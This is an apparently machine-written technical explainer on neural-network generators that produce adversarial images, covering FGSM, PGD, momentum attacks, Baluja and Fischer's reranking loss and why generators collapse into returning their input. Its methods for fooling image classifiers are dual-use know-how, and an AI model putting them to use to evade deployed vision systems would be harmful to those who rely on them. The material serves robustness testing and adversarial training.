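# Feed-forward generators of adversarial examples and the losses that stop them from returning their input

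## How a network is trained to produce adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual way to make one is to search for the alteration by calculating how the model's error responds to each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly, sometimes repeatedly. A feed-forward generator is a second neural network that replaces this search. It learns during training to turn clean images into adversarial ones, and afterwards it alters any new image in a single pass. Researchers build these generators to test classifiers quickly and to produce large numbers of adversarial examples for training more robust classifiers.

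### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. Softmax, usually the last step, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, most often the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

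A very small change to an image can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a panda and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, reprints this example.

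Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Even a tiny ε can change the sum substantially when n is large, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect. Wiyatno and colleagues list several rival explanations and regard the question as open.

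The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image x′ and the clean image x. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand. Both kinds of attack must keep the perturbation within a budget, and *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the three usual ways to measure its size. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. In a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L∞ of 0.01, an L2 of 0.28 and an L0 of 784. Brightening one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2, but an L∞ of 0.28 and an L0 of 1.

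Budgets are conventions, and they vary a lot with the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the full brightness range. They noted that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, so people can still read the result.

### Searching image by image

The cheapest search takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

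x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where y is the correct label. For a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) has it, the attacker puts the target label in place of y and subtracts the step. The whole thing costs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that speed was the purpose of FGSM, and that it does not look for the smallest perturbation that would do.

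Iterative attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. The plain version, I-FGSM, takes T steps of size ε/T. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes it, starts from a random point near the image and clips the result back into the budget. MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), adds a running memory of past gradients:

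g ← μ · g + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, then x′ ← x′ + (ε/T) · sign(g)

With μ at zero, this is I-FGSM again. Momentum matters most when the attacker uses the image on a different classifier. Dong and colleagues made untargeted examples with the network Inception v3. FGSM fooled that network 72.3% of the time, and both iterative methods fooled it every time. On a second network, Inception v4, the rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM, so taking more steps improved the attack there only with momentum.

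Per-image optimisation is the slowest and most careful option. It fixes no budget in advance. For each image it minimises a sum such as

λ · ‖x′ − x‖ − J(x′, y)

which rewards a small change and a large classification error together. The weight λ has to strike a balance between the two, and the attacker may have to run the optimisation again with other weights before a misclassified image turns up. A generator's training loss has much the same shape, and the problem of the weight comes along with it.

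### Moving the search into training

Each of these attacks starts over for every image and needs the classifier's gradients each time. Artistic style transfer once had the same problem. Gatys and colleagues rendered a photograph in a painter's style by gradient descent on its pixels, and Ulyanov and colleagues then trained a network to do this in one pass.

Baluja and Fischer, in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), applied that idea to adversarial examples, training one network for each target class. Hayes and Danezis, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), trained a network to turn random noise into a single pattern that causes most images to be misclassified. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues covered both kinds of attack in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, posted in December 2017 and published at the computer vision conference CVPR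 in 2018. They also fixed a limit on the perturbation's size, which Baluja and Fischer had not done. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced AdvGAN, which adds a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, to push the generator towards realistic output.

### One training step

Baluja and Fischer's MNIST experiment is one of the simplest examples. It uses a small classifier that labels 98.6% of digits correctly and a generator whose only task is to make that classifier output 7.

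A step begins with a clean image, say of a 3. The classifier processes it and ranks 3 first. A fixed rule edits that output into the desired one, with 7 on top. Next the generator g takes the same clean image and produces an altered image x′ = g(x), which goes through the classifier f in turn. The loss then adds up two errors:

loss = β · L_X(x′, x) + L_Y(f(x′), desired output)

The input-space loss, L_X, is the distance between the altered image and the clean one. The output-space loss, L_Y, is the distance between the classifier's output for the altered image and the target output. The weight β sets the importance of staying close to the original. If the two terms are poorly combined, the generator can learn to return its input unchanged.

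Now the gradient has to get back to the generator. Backpropagation, the usual chain-rule procedure for training networks, carries the output error backwards through every layer of the classifier until it arrives at the pixels of x′. The distance error joins it there, and the sum continues into the generator's weights θ:

∂loss/∂θ = (∂loss/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ)

The classifier's own weights stay frozen throughout. Only θ changes, and the next image comes up.

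The first factor in that product is a gradient with respect to pixels, the same kind of quantity that FGSM computes. FGSM uses it once, on one image. Training stores its effect in θ, where it adds to the effects of all the other images. Once training ends, the generator therefore needs neither gradients nor the classifier, and producing an adversarial example only requires evaluating g(x). Baluja and Fischer think this is faster than even FGSM, as long as the generator is not much bigger than the classifier, because it needs no backward pass.

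Training does not need correct labels either, at least in their version, because the target output is derived from the classifier's own output. Against Inception ResNet v2, a large classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, they trained each generator for 6,400 steps of 20 images, a tenth of one pass through the data. They report that this took hours, while training the classifier had taken weeks.

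Each of these generators is trained for only one classifier and one target class, so testing five generator designs on four targets required twenty separate training runs. A generator used alone also makes only one attempt per image, while an iterative attack can check the classifier's output and continue if the first steps fail.

### Whole images, perturbations and universal patterns

The generator can output either a complete new image or only a perturbation to add to the original. A generator of the first kind has to redraw the whole image, including the parts that don't need to change. Baluja and Fischer's whole-image generators lost fine detail, such as sharp edges, because their layers shrink the image and then enlarge it again. They still fooled Inception ResNet v2 more often than the perturbation generators did. The perturbation generators kept more of the original image and concentrated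 their changes in its edges and corners.

Poursaeed and colleagues considered both forms and chose to generate perturbations because this gives better control over the size of the change. They can scale down a perturbation that is too large before adding it to the image. AdvGAN's generator also produces a perturbation.

A generator can produce a different perturbation for each image or a universal perturbation, which is one pattern used for every image. An image-dependent generator takes the clean image as its input. A generator of universal perturbations takes no image as input. Hayes and Danezis give theirs 100 random numbers, and Poursaeed and colleagues use a fixed pattern of random noise. The training loop is almost the same, except that the same perturbation has to work on many images. With no pixel value allowed to change by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, one universal perturbation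 changed the label that the classifier VGG-16 gave to 83.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

In practice the two kinds overlap, because a generator that takes the image as input may make little use of it. One of Baluja and Fischer's image-dependent generators, with soccer ball as its target, added nearly the same faint piece of a ball to every photograph.

### Who has access to what, and what counts as success

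In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients. FGSM and PGD need these gradients for every image. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-whitebox" for attacks that use a generator, which needs full access to the classifier during training and none afterwards. The term can be slightly misleading, because the generator still attacks the same classifier that supplied the gradients.

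In the transfer setting, the attacker trains the generator through a source model and then tests the resulting examples on models that played no part in training. Transferability is the degree to which the examples still fool those models.

A black-box attacker cannot see inside the victim classifier but may be able to send it images and observe its outputs. Xiao and colleagues used these outputs to train a stand-in classifier that imitates the victim, and used the stand-in to train the generator. When the stand-in was trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded against one MNIST classifier 30.7% of the time. The rate rose to 93.4% when they alternated between updating the stand-in and the generator, and kept querying the victim with the generator's latest output.

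Comparisons of these percentages require care because papers count different things. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal, but the choice of test images varies. Baluja and Fischer leave out images that the classifier already assigned to the target class. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first label was right. Hayes and Danezis report an error rate instead.

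Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right. An attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80. The attack also changes the predicted label on 10 of the 20 images the classifier already had wrong, and 2 of those 10 become correct. The fooling rate is 70%, the success rate among images that were originally right is 75%, and the error rate against the true labels is 78%. A generator that returned its input unchanged would have a fooling rate of zero but still an error rate of 20%.

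### What the generators are for

The simpler use of a trained generator is to test a classifier. Running the generator over a large image collection is fast, on the order of milliseconds per image according to Poursaeed and colleagues, and the share of labels that change gives a quick estimate of how fragile the classifier is. This estimate covers only that one generator, though, and a classifier that resists it may still be fooled by a slower attack.

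The other use is adversarial training, in which developers mix adversarial examples into a classifier's training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST and reduced one type of network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the task as two nested problems, in which PGD finds a damaging perturbation and training then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss on it. The inner search has to be repeated as the weights change, so a way to produce examples with little compute is attractive.

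Baluja and Fischer valued variety in adversarial examples as much as speed in generating them. Earlier work had found that adversarial training protected a classifier only against the kind of attack it had trained on, and their generators produced changes that looked very different from one design to the next. They proposed training several generators against a half-trained classifier, swapping part of each training batch for the generators' successful outputs, and replacing any generator that stopped succeeding. They did not test this, and Xiao and colleagues likewise claimed only that AdvGAN might speed up adversarial training.

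## Why a generator can end up returning its input

A generator that copies its input minimizes one of the two terms in its training loss, because the distance between its output and the clean image is zero. The other term, the output-space loss, determines whether copying also gives a low total loss. If that term is badly chosen or too weak, training ends in an identity mapping, where the generator returns its input unchanged or changes it too little to alter the classifier's answer.

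Over all the training images, the loss is

Σ [ β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), r) ]

where r is the output the attacker would like the classifier to give. Three separate routes lead from this formula to the identity mapping. The desired output r can be one that the clean image already produces. The weight β can be so large that the best perturbation is too small to change the label. Or the classifier can be so flat around the clean image that training gets almost no gradient and stalls there, even though a better perturbation exists. Lowering β is the obvious fix, but it only deals reliably with the heavy penalty.

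### When the clean image is already the right answer

If r is y = f(x), the classifier's output on the clean image, and both terms are ordinary distances, then a generator that copies its input brings both terms to zero, the lowest value either can take. Copying the input therefore minimizes the loss for any classifier and any β, including β = 0.

It is easy to accidentally write a loss that a generator can minimize by returning its input. In Baluja and Fischer's general formula, L_Y compares f(g(x)) with f(x), and only their remark that L_Y needs a special form "to avoid learning the identity function" rules out a plain distance, which would be zero when g(x) = x. Before comparing the two, they edit f(x) with a rule called a reranking function.

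Even then, copying the input is almost the right answer for an image that already belongs to the target class, because its edited output is nearly the same as its clean one. About one in ten MNIST digits belongs to any given target class, so if Baluja and Fischer counted these images, an identity mapping would seem to succeed about 10% of the time.

An attacker with no particular target can train the generator to maximise the difference between f(g(x)) and f(x). The clean image x is then the worst possible output, although the gradient there is still zero if the difference is squared.

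### When the distance penalty is too heavy

Now let r differ from y. For a small perturbation δ, the classifier's output is approximately y + Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each output and one column for each pixel value. With squared Euclidean distances in both terms, the loss for one image becomes

β‖δ‖² + ‖y + Jδ − r‖²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to δ is zero:

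2βδ + 2Jᵀ(Jδ − (r − y)) = 0

Collecting the terms in δ gives (βI + JᵀJ)δ = Jᵀ(r − y), where I is the identity matrix, and so

δ = (βI + JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ(r − y)

This is ridge regression, so if J stretches a perturbation along one direction in pixel space by a factor s, the solution achieves a fraction s²/(s² + β) of the desired change in the matching output direction. That fraction is one half when β equals s² and one tenth when β is nine times s². When β is much larger than s² in every direction, δ is roughly Jᵀ(r − y)/β, so doubling β roughly halves the perturbation.

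The perturbation never quite reaches zero under this loss, but it can be too small to change the label. The target class has to score higher than the class currently ranked first, and an output that has moved only a tenth of the way there usually keeps its original label.

Penalising the length β‖δ‖ instead of its square can hold δ at exactly zero. The slope of that penalty is β however small δ is, so in the linearised problem δ = 0 is an exact minimum whenever β is at least ‖2Jᵀ(r − y)‖. The gradient of the length is δ/‖δ‖, which is undefined at zero. *Learning to Initialize Gradient Descent Using Gradient Descent* (2020) handles a loss of this kind by adding a little noise to a zero starting point.

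The formula gives the best δ for each image separately, while a generator uses the same weights for all images. A larger generator can come closer to these separate solutions, but that doesn't help if those solutions fail.

A weighted sum of losses guarantees neither the size of the perturbation nor a change of label. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes two formulations that each guarantee one of these. The first fixes the size of the perturbation, but the label might not change. The second requires the label to change and minimises the size of the perturbation, which may still be large enough for a person to notice.

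Baluja and Fischer trained three generator designs on MNIST at three values of β, for all ten target digits. At β = 0.010, the average success rates were 69.1%, 61.8% and 66.6%. At β = 0.001, they rose to 95.9%, 89.2% and 91.4%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. At β = 0.010, the researchers found no 0 that the generator could turn into a 1, but this problem did not occur at either smaller value.

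Their figures also suggest what happened to the failures. At β = 0.010, fewer than one image in a hundred was a failure in which the classifier ranked the original class second. If the classifier had given most of the failed digits some third label, the original class would often have come second. Most of them therefore probably kept their original label, which would mean that the generator was in practice an identity mapping for roughly a third of the images.

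Per-image attacks can avoid this by adjusting the weight during the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, does so with a modified binary search, described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). But a generator trained with a single β has to use it for every image, however far the image is from the classifier's decision boundary.

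### When the classifier is flat around the clean image

The Jacobian in the formula depends on which output the loss uses. If the loss uses probabilities, J includes the slope of the softmax, which *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives as p(1 − p) for a class with probability p. The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about a millionth when p is 0.999999. A classifier whose probabilities are this close to 0 or 1 is saturated.

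At the clean image, the gradient of the output term is −2Jᵀ(r − y). If J is close to zero, this gradient is small even when the attacker wants a very different output and r − y is large. The linearised formula then predicts a tiny δ, as it does when β is too large.

The straight-line approximation holds only close to the clean image. Further away, the classifier's output changes steeply at a decision boundary, and a perturbation that crosses it may have a much lower total loss. A generator that returns its input has stopped training at a local minimum or on a plateau, where the gradient contains almost no information about this better solution.

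### A worked example with one pixel

The numbers in this illustration come from an invented classifier and not from any experiment. The image is a single number x. The probability of the target class is p = σ(kx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the decision boundary is at x = 0 and k controls how sharp it is. The clean input is x = −1, and the desired probability is 0.6. The loss is

βδ² + 2(p − 0.6)²

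with the factor of 2 because the other class misses its own goal of 0.4 by the same amount. The attack works if p exceeds 0.5, which requires δ to be larger than 1. Gradient descent starts from δ = 0 and takes small steps.

| k | β | Clean p | δ where descent stops | Final p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 0.594 | Target class |
| 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.030 | Unchanged |
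| 12 | 0.01 | 0.000006 | 0.01 | 0.000007 | Unchanged |

With k = 4 and β = 1, descent has found the true minimum. The loss is 0.67 at δ = 0.13 and 1.02 at δ = 1, where the label is about to flip. Because a successful attack has a higher loss than this minimum, a better optimiser would not produce one.

With k = 12 and β = 0.01, descent stops at a loss of 0.72, although the loss is only 0.011 at δ = 1.03, where the attack would work. The loss has a hump between these two points, with its peak near δ = 0.29. The peak is only about 0.0004 above the loss at the stopping point, but small downhill steps can't cross it. Reducing β below roughly 0.003 removes the hump, but the gradient at the start is still about 930 times smaller than it is for k = 4.

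Dividing the logit by 3 before applying σ reduces k from 12 to 4. Descent on the rescaled classifier then ends at δ = 1.10, and the original classifier gives the resulting input a target probability of 0.76.

The linearised formula is reasonably accurate for the two failures, predicting δ of 0.08 and 0.009. For the successful attack it predicts 4.1 instead of 1.1, because it is linearised at the clean input and doesn't account for the sigmoid steepening at the boundary. The formula is therefore useful for spotting a stall near zero, but it doesn't reliably predict how large a successful perturbation must be.

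### Evidence that saturation weakens attacks

Saturation made attacks fail before anyone had trained a generator. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, divides the logits by a large constant during training and removes the constant when the classifier is in use. This pushes the probabilities very close to 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the gradients became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, and several standard attacks failed, including FGSM. Attacks using the optimiser L-BFGS worked again when the objective was based on logits. Dividing the logits by a constant inside the attack also fixed the problem.

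Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same problem in classifiers with no such defence. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant larger than one also multiplies the gaps between its outputs, so large weights can produce extreme logits without changing the ranking of the classes. The cross-entropy for the correct label is then almost zero, and so is its gradient. Many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸.

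Rerunning an attack on the images that survived it, this time aiming at the second most likely class to make the loss large, lowered one TinyImageNet classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 3.36%. Under PGD, which takes several steps from random starting points, accuracy fell from 2.02% to 0.40%, so the ordinary PGD attack had already removed most of the apparent robustness. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also reduced the problem. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, rerunning FGSM in this way lowered accuracy by a further 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and 4.48 points with it.

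The pattern is the same under PGD, but the losses are smaller. On the same two classifiers, Lee and Chandrakasan measured further losses of 0.87 points without weight decay and 0.19 points with it. On a version with layers four times as wide, the further losses were 19.48 points under FGSM and 4.51 under PGD.

All these results concern per-image attacks, and they don't measure how often saturation ruins a generator's training. Saturation might do less harm to a generator, because its weights are shared across images. An image with no gradient contributes nothing to an update, but other images still do, and what the generator learns from them may also produce a perturbation that works on the saturated image. If the classifier is saturated on nearly every training image, the generator has little gradient to learn from.

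Using logits avoids the vanishing factor. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, which attacks an image-captioning system, uses a logit loss whose slope with respect to the target word's logit is −1 until that word leads by a set margin. A logarithmic loss on the target's probability p also keeps a strong gradient, because its derivative cancels the factor of p that makes the slope vanish.

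Attacking the logits does not always help. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) studies classifiers that average over randomly sampled weights. An attack on averaged logits did better than the original attack against one such model, but not against a Bayesian neural network, whose output is a probability by definition. For that network, computing the gradient through logits distorted the gradient.

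### Why maximising a difference starts with no gradient

Suppose the generator's job is to push the classifier's output or internal features as far as possible from their clean values. Let h be the chosen output or layer, and let

D(δ) = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖²

Its gradient is

∇D = 2J(x + δ)ᵀ(h(x + δ) − h(x))

where J is now the Jacobian of h. At δ = 0 the second factor is exactly zero, so the gradient is too, however sensitive the classifier may be.

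Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, also has zero gradient at δ = 0. If pᵢ are the clean image's probabilities and qᵢ are the altered image's, the divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and its gradient with respect to δ is −Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ)∇qᵢ. At δ = 0 every ratio pᵢ/qᵢ equals 1, so the gradient becomes −∇Σ qᵢ, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.

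The gradient of D is zero at the clean image because D is smooth and has its minimum there, not because of saturation. An attacker who maximises D therefore starts at its lowest point, with no gradient to follow.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) had to deal with this in a method for training smoother classifiers, which needs the small perturbation that changes a classifier's output distribution most. Since the first derivative is zero, the method uses the second-order approximation

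D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the clean image. For the squared difference, H is 2JᵀJ. One step of gradient ascent with step size η replaces δ by (I + ηH)δ. Along a direction in which H has the eigenvalue λ, the perturbation grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ at every step. If ηλ is 0.1, for instance, a perturbation of 0.001 grows a thousandfold in about 73 steps, as long as the approximation holds. A perturbation of exactly zero stays at zero.

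The point is therefore unstable, and almost any nudge is enough to leave it. *Virtual Adversarial Training* starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by H, estimated from gradients taken a short distance from the image. This turns the direction towards the most sensitive one unless the random start is perpendicular to it. One round was enough for good performance on several benchmarks.

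*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses a simpler fix in its training method, TRADES. The inner attack maximises the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and altered images, so it first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel. Random starts remain common in per-image attacks. The attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) starts from a random direction and also divides each gradient by its average magnitude. This division would help when the gradient is weak, but not when it is exactly zero.

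Pixel noise changes a classifier's output only slightly. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) compared starting points for attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Uniform random noise gave logits 0.38 apart on average, compared with 6.41 for their own method. Their method picks a random direction w in output space and maximises wᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)). The gradient of this objective at the clean image is Jᵀw, which is generally not zero because the difference is not squared. A relativistic loss, which applies cross-entropy to the difference between adversarial and clean logits, also has a gradient there.

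For a generator, the nudge usually comes from its random initial weights. A whole-image generator at first produces images quite unlike its input, and has to learn to copy. A perturbation generator with small initial weights starts much closer to the flat point, and one whose last layer starts at exactly zero would get no update from D. Baluja and Fischer found that their whole-image generators trained successfully more often than their perturbation generators. That fits this explanation, but they trained towards a desired output instead of maximising a difference, and they didn't test the effect of the starting point separately.

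A distance penalty can pull the generator back to the flat point after it leaves. With the penalty included, the loss near the clean image is roughly β‖δ‖² − ‖Jδ‖². If β is larger than the square of J's largest singular value, every small perturbation raises the loss, so δ = 0 becomes a stable local minimum. When h is the vector of probabilities, saturation makes this more likely because it shrinks J. Saturation also slows the perturbation's growth under KL divergence, because the second derivatives of the divergence contain the same softmax slopes, which vanish at saturation.

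Vanishing KL gradients can hinder generator training too. In a related setting, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, trained a generator to produce images on which a victim classifier and a copy of it disagree, so that the copy could learn from them. As the copy improves, the two networks' outputs converge and the KL gradient shrinks. The gradient of the sum of absolute differences between logits doesn't shrink in this way, because it depends on the sign of each difference and not on its size. Truong and colleagues extracted more accurate copies with this loss. However, their loss compares two networks on one image, and their generator has no clean image to return.

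### Failures that resemble the identity mapping

A generator can also add a perturbation that is far from zero but nearly the same for every image. This is a failure only if the attacker wanted perturbations fitted to each image rather than a universal one. For example, Baluja and Fischer's generator added a faint soccer ball to its images, which changed the label of some photographs but not others. They suggest that keeping the perturbation in the same corner or along the edges lowers the output-space loss because it disturbs the classifier's other top classes less.

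Sparse attacks change only a few pixels. A generator for such attacks may produce a perturbation and a mask that selects where to apply it. A heavy penalty on the mask can leave the mask empty, and the generator then returns the clean image unchanged, even if the perturbation is large.

Success rates alone don't distinguish these cases. An identity mapping and an empty mask both leave every label unchanged, while a single pattern used on every image may often fool the classifier. Measuring the size of δ before and after the mask separates an identity mapping from an empty mask, and comparing δ across images reveals the repeated pattern.

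## Shaping the desired output and penalising change to the image

A generator that copies its input can't bring the output-space loss to zero if the desired output ranks the target class first. Baluja and Fischer build on this by specifying the whole list of probabilities that the classifier should give for the altered image. They call their generator an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN).

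For a target class t, the general training loss from the previous section becomes

Σ [ β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)) ]

L₂ is a loss based on Euclidean distance, and r now stands for the reranking function.

The argument for this loss is that an attack only has to change the top class. The rest of the classifier's output can stay roughly the same, and a smaller change to the output should need a smaller change to the image. In *Learning to Attack*, the AAAI version of their paper, Baluja and Fischer (2018) present small changes to both the classifier's outputs and the image as aims.

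### The reranking function

The function starts from the classifier's probabilities y for the clean image. It replaces the target's entry with α times the largest entry, where α is greater than 1, and then rescales the list so that it adds up to 1:

r(y, t)ₖ = α · max(y) / S for the target class, and yₖ / S for every other class

where S is the sum of the entries after the replacement.

Suppose a digit classifier with only four classes gives the probabilities below for a handwritten 3, and the target is 7. The largest probability is 0.60, so with α = 1.5 the entry for 7 becomes 0.90. The entries now add up to 1.80, and dividing each by 1.80 gives the desired output.

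| Digit | Clean output | After replacement | Desired output | One-hot alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0 |

The 7 comes first, and the other digits keep their order and proportions, so 3 is still 2.4 times as probable as 8.

The last column is a one-hot vector, which gives the target a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer mention it as the simplest choice for r, but they prefer reranking because it uses information already in y, which they expect to give better reconstructions of the image.

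α sets how far the target class should lead the others in the desired output. When the classifier is almost certain about the clean image, the target class's desired probability is close to α/(1 + α), and the original class gets nearly all the rest. These probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4 for α = 1.5, and about 0.91 and 0.09 for α = 10. As α grows, the desired output approaches the one-hot vector for the target class, so using that vector instead amounts to reranking with a very large α.

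### Why keeping the order should reduce distortion

In the example, the classifier gives 8 a probability of 0.25, presumably because the handwritten 3 shares some curves with an 8. With a one-hot target, the generator would have to remove those traces of an 8 as well as the evidence for a 3, which requires extra changes to the image that the attack doesn't need. The squared distance from the clean output is 0.24 for the reranked output and 1.24 for the one-hot vector. In the linearised formula derived earlier, the perturbation δ is proportional to the gap between the desired and clean outputs, so a closer target gives a smaller perturbation.

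A nearer goal also pulls less strongly away from the clean image. The one-pixel classifier from the previous section shows both effects. With two classes and α = 1.5, the reranked goal is always 0.6, the value used there. The table below keeps k = 4 and compares that goal with a one-hot goal of 1.

| β | Desired probability | δ where descent stops | Final p | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.59 | Target class |
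| 0.01 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.95 | Target class |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.37 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.67 | Target class |

With the light penalty, both the one-hot and reranked goals change the label, but the one-hot goal makes the perturbation about 60% larger for no benefit. With the heavier penalty, only the one-hot goal changes the label. Reranking therefore keeps the image closer to the original, but it does not help prevent an identity mapping, and it can make a near-identity mapping more likely if β stays the same.

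A one-hot goal with β = 0.7 gives δ = 1.10, the same perturbation that reranking gives with β = 0.01. So for a single image and two classes, adjusting β would have the same effect as adjusting α. But a generator uses one β for all images, and a β small enough for the hardest image is too small for the easy ones. On those, a one-hot goal keeps pushing the target's probability towards 1, while a reranked goal stops pushing at about 0.6.

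The loss preserves the order of the classes unevenly, and when the classifier is very confident about an image, it mainly fixes the top two places. For example, a more confident output might have probabilities of 0.98, 0.012, 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, where the last class is the target. Reranking gives the target about 0.595 and the original class 0.397, and the other three share less than 0.01. Swapping the two largest of those three adds only about 0.00002 to the squared error, while leaving the image unchanged gives an error of 0.69.

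### Results on MNIST

Baluja and Fischer tested three generator designs on MNIST, all of which produce whole images. The first has two fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before, followed by the output image. The second has three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer. The third also starts with three convolutional layers, then enlarges the result from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 to 28 by 28. They trained each design for ten targets at three values of β, giving 90 generators, all with α at 1.5.

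The table's figures are averages over the ten targets. The fourth column counts only successful attacks. The last column gives the average change in rank of the non-target classes among successful attacks. Its main figure covers the top five classes, and the figure in brackets covers all nine.

| Generator | β | Target class first | Original class second | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.010 | 69.1% | 91.7% | 0.93 (0.99) |
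| Fully connected | 0.005 | 84.1% | 93.4% | 0.98 (1.04) |
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 1.04 (1.13) |
| Convolutional | 0.010 | 61.8% | 93.8% | 0.81 (0.87) |
| Convolutional | 0.005 | 77.7% | 95.8% | 0.83 (0.89) |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 89.2% | 97.4% | 0.86 (0.93) |
| Convolutional with enlargement | 0.010 | 66.6% | 95.5% | 0.79 (0.85) |
| Convolutional with enlargement | 0.005 | 82.5% | 96.6% | 0.83 (0.90) |
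| Convolutional with enlargement | 0.001 | 91.4% | 97.5% | 0.89 (0.97) |

Reducing β tenfold raises the success rate by 25 to 27 percentage points in all three designs. The fully connected generator succeeds most often at every β but is the worst at keeping the original order.

If nine classes were shuffled at random, each would move about three places on average, so a change of about one place means much of the order survives. As β falls, the original class comes second more reliably, but the average change in rank goes up slightly. This is plausible under a squared error that puts most of its weight on the top two places and very little on the rest.

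Baluja and Fischer show the loss of fidelity only in pictures and give no average distances, so readers cannot calculate how much distortion comes with each extra point of success. At β = 0.005, most of the digits keep their shape and the background stays empty. Typically, part of a faint stroke becomes darker. In digits that the generator turns into a 1, vertical strokes become more prominent.

### How much of the order is due to reranking?

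The original class might come second so often because the images change so little. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured the true label's rank after several attacks on ImageNet photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation and has no term that preserves the order of the other classes. With 1,000 optimisation steps for each weight it tried, it left the true label at an average rank of 2.6 out of 1,000 classes. With 30 steps, it produced larger perturbations and the average rank was 20.4. MI-FGSM, which pushes the true label down directly and changes the image much more, left it at an average rank of 404.4.

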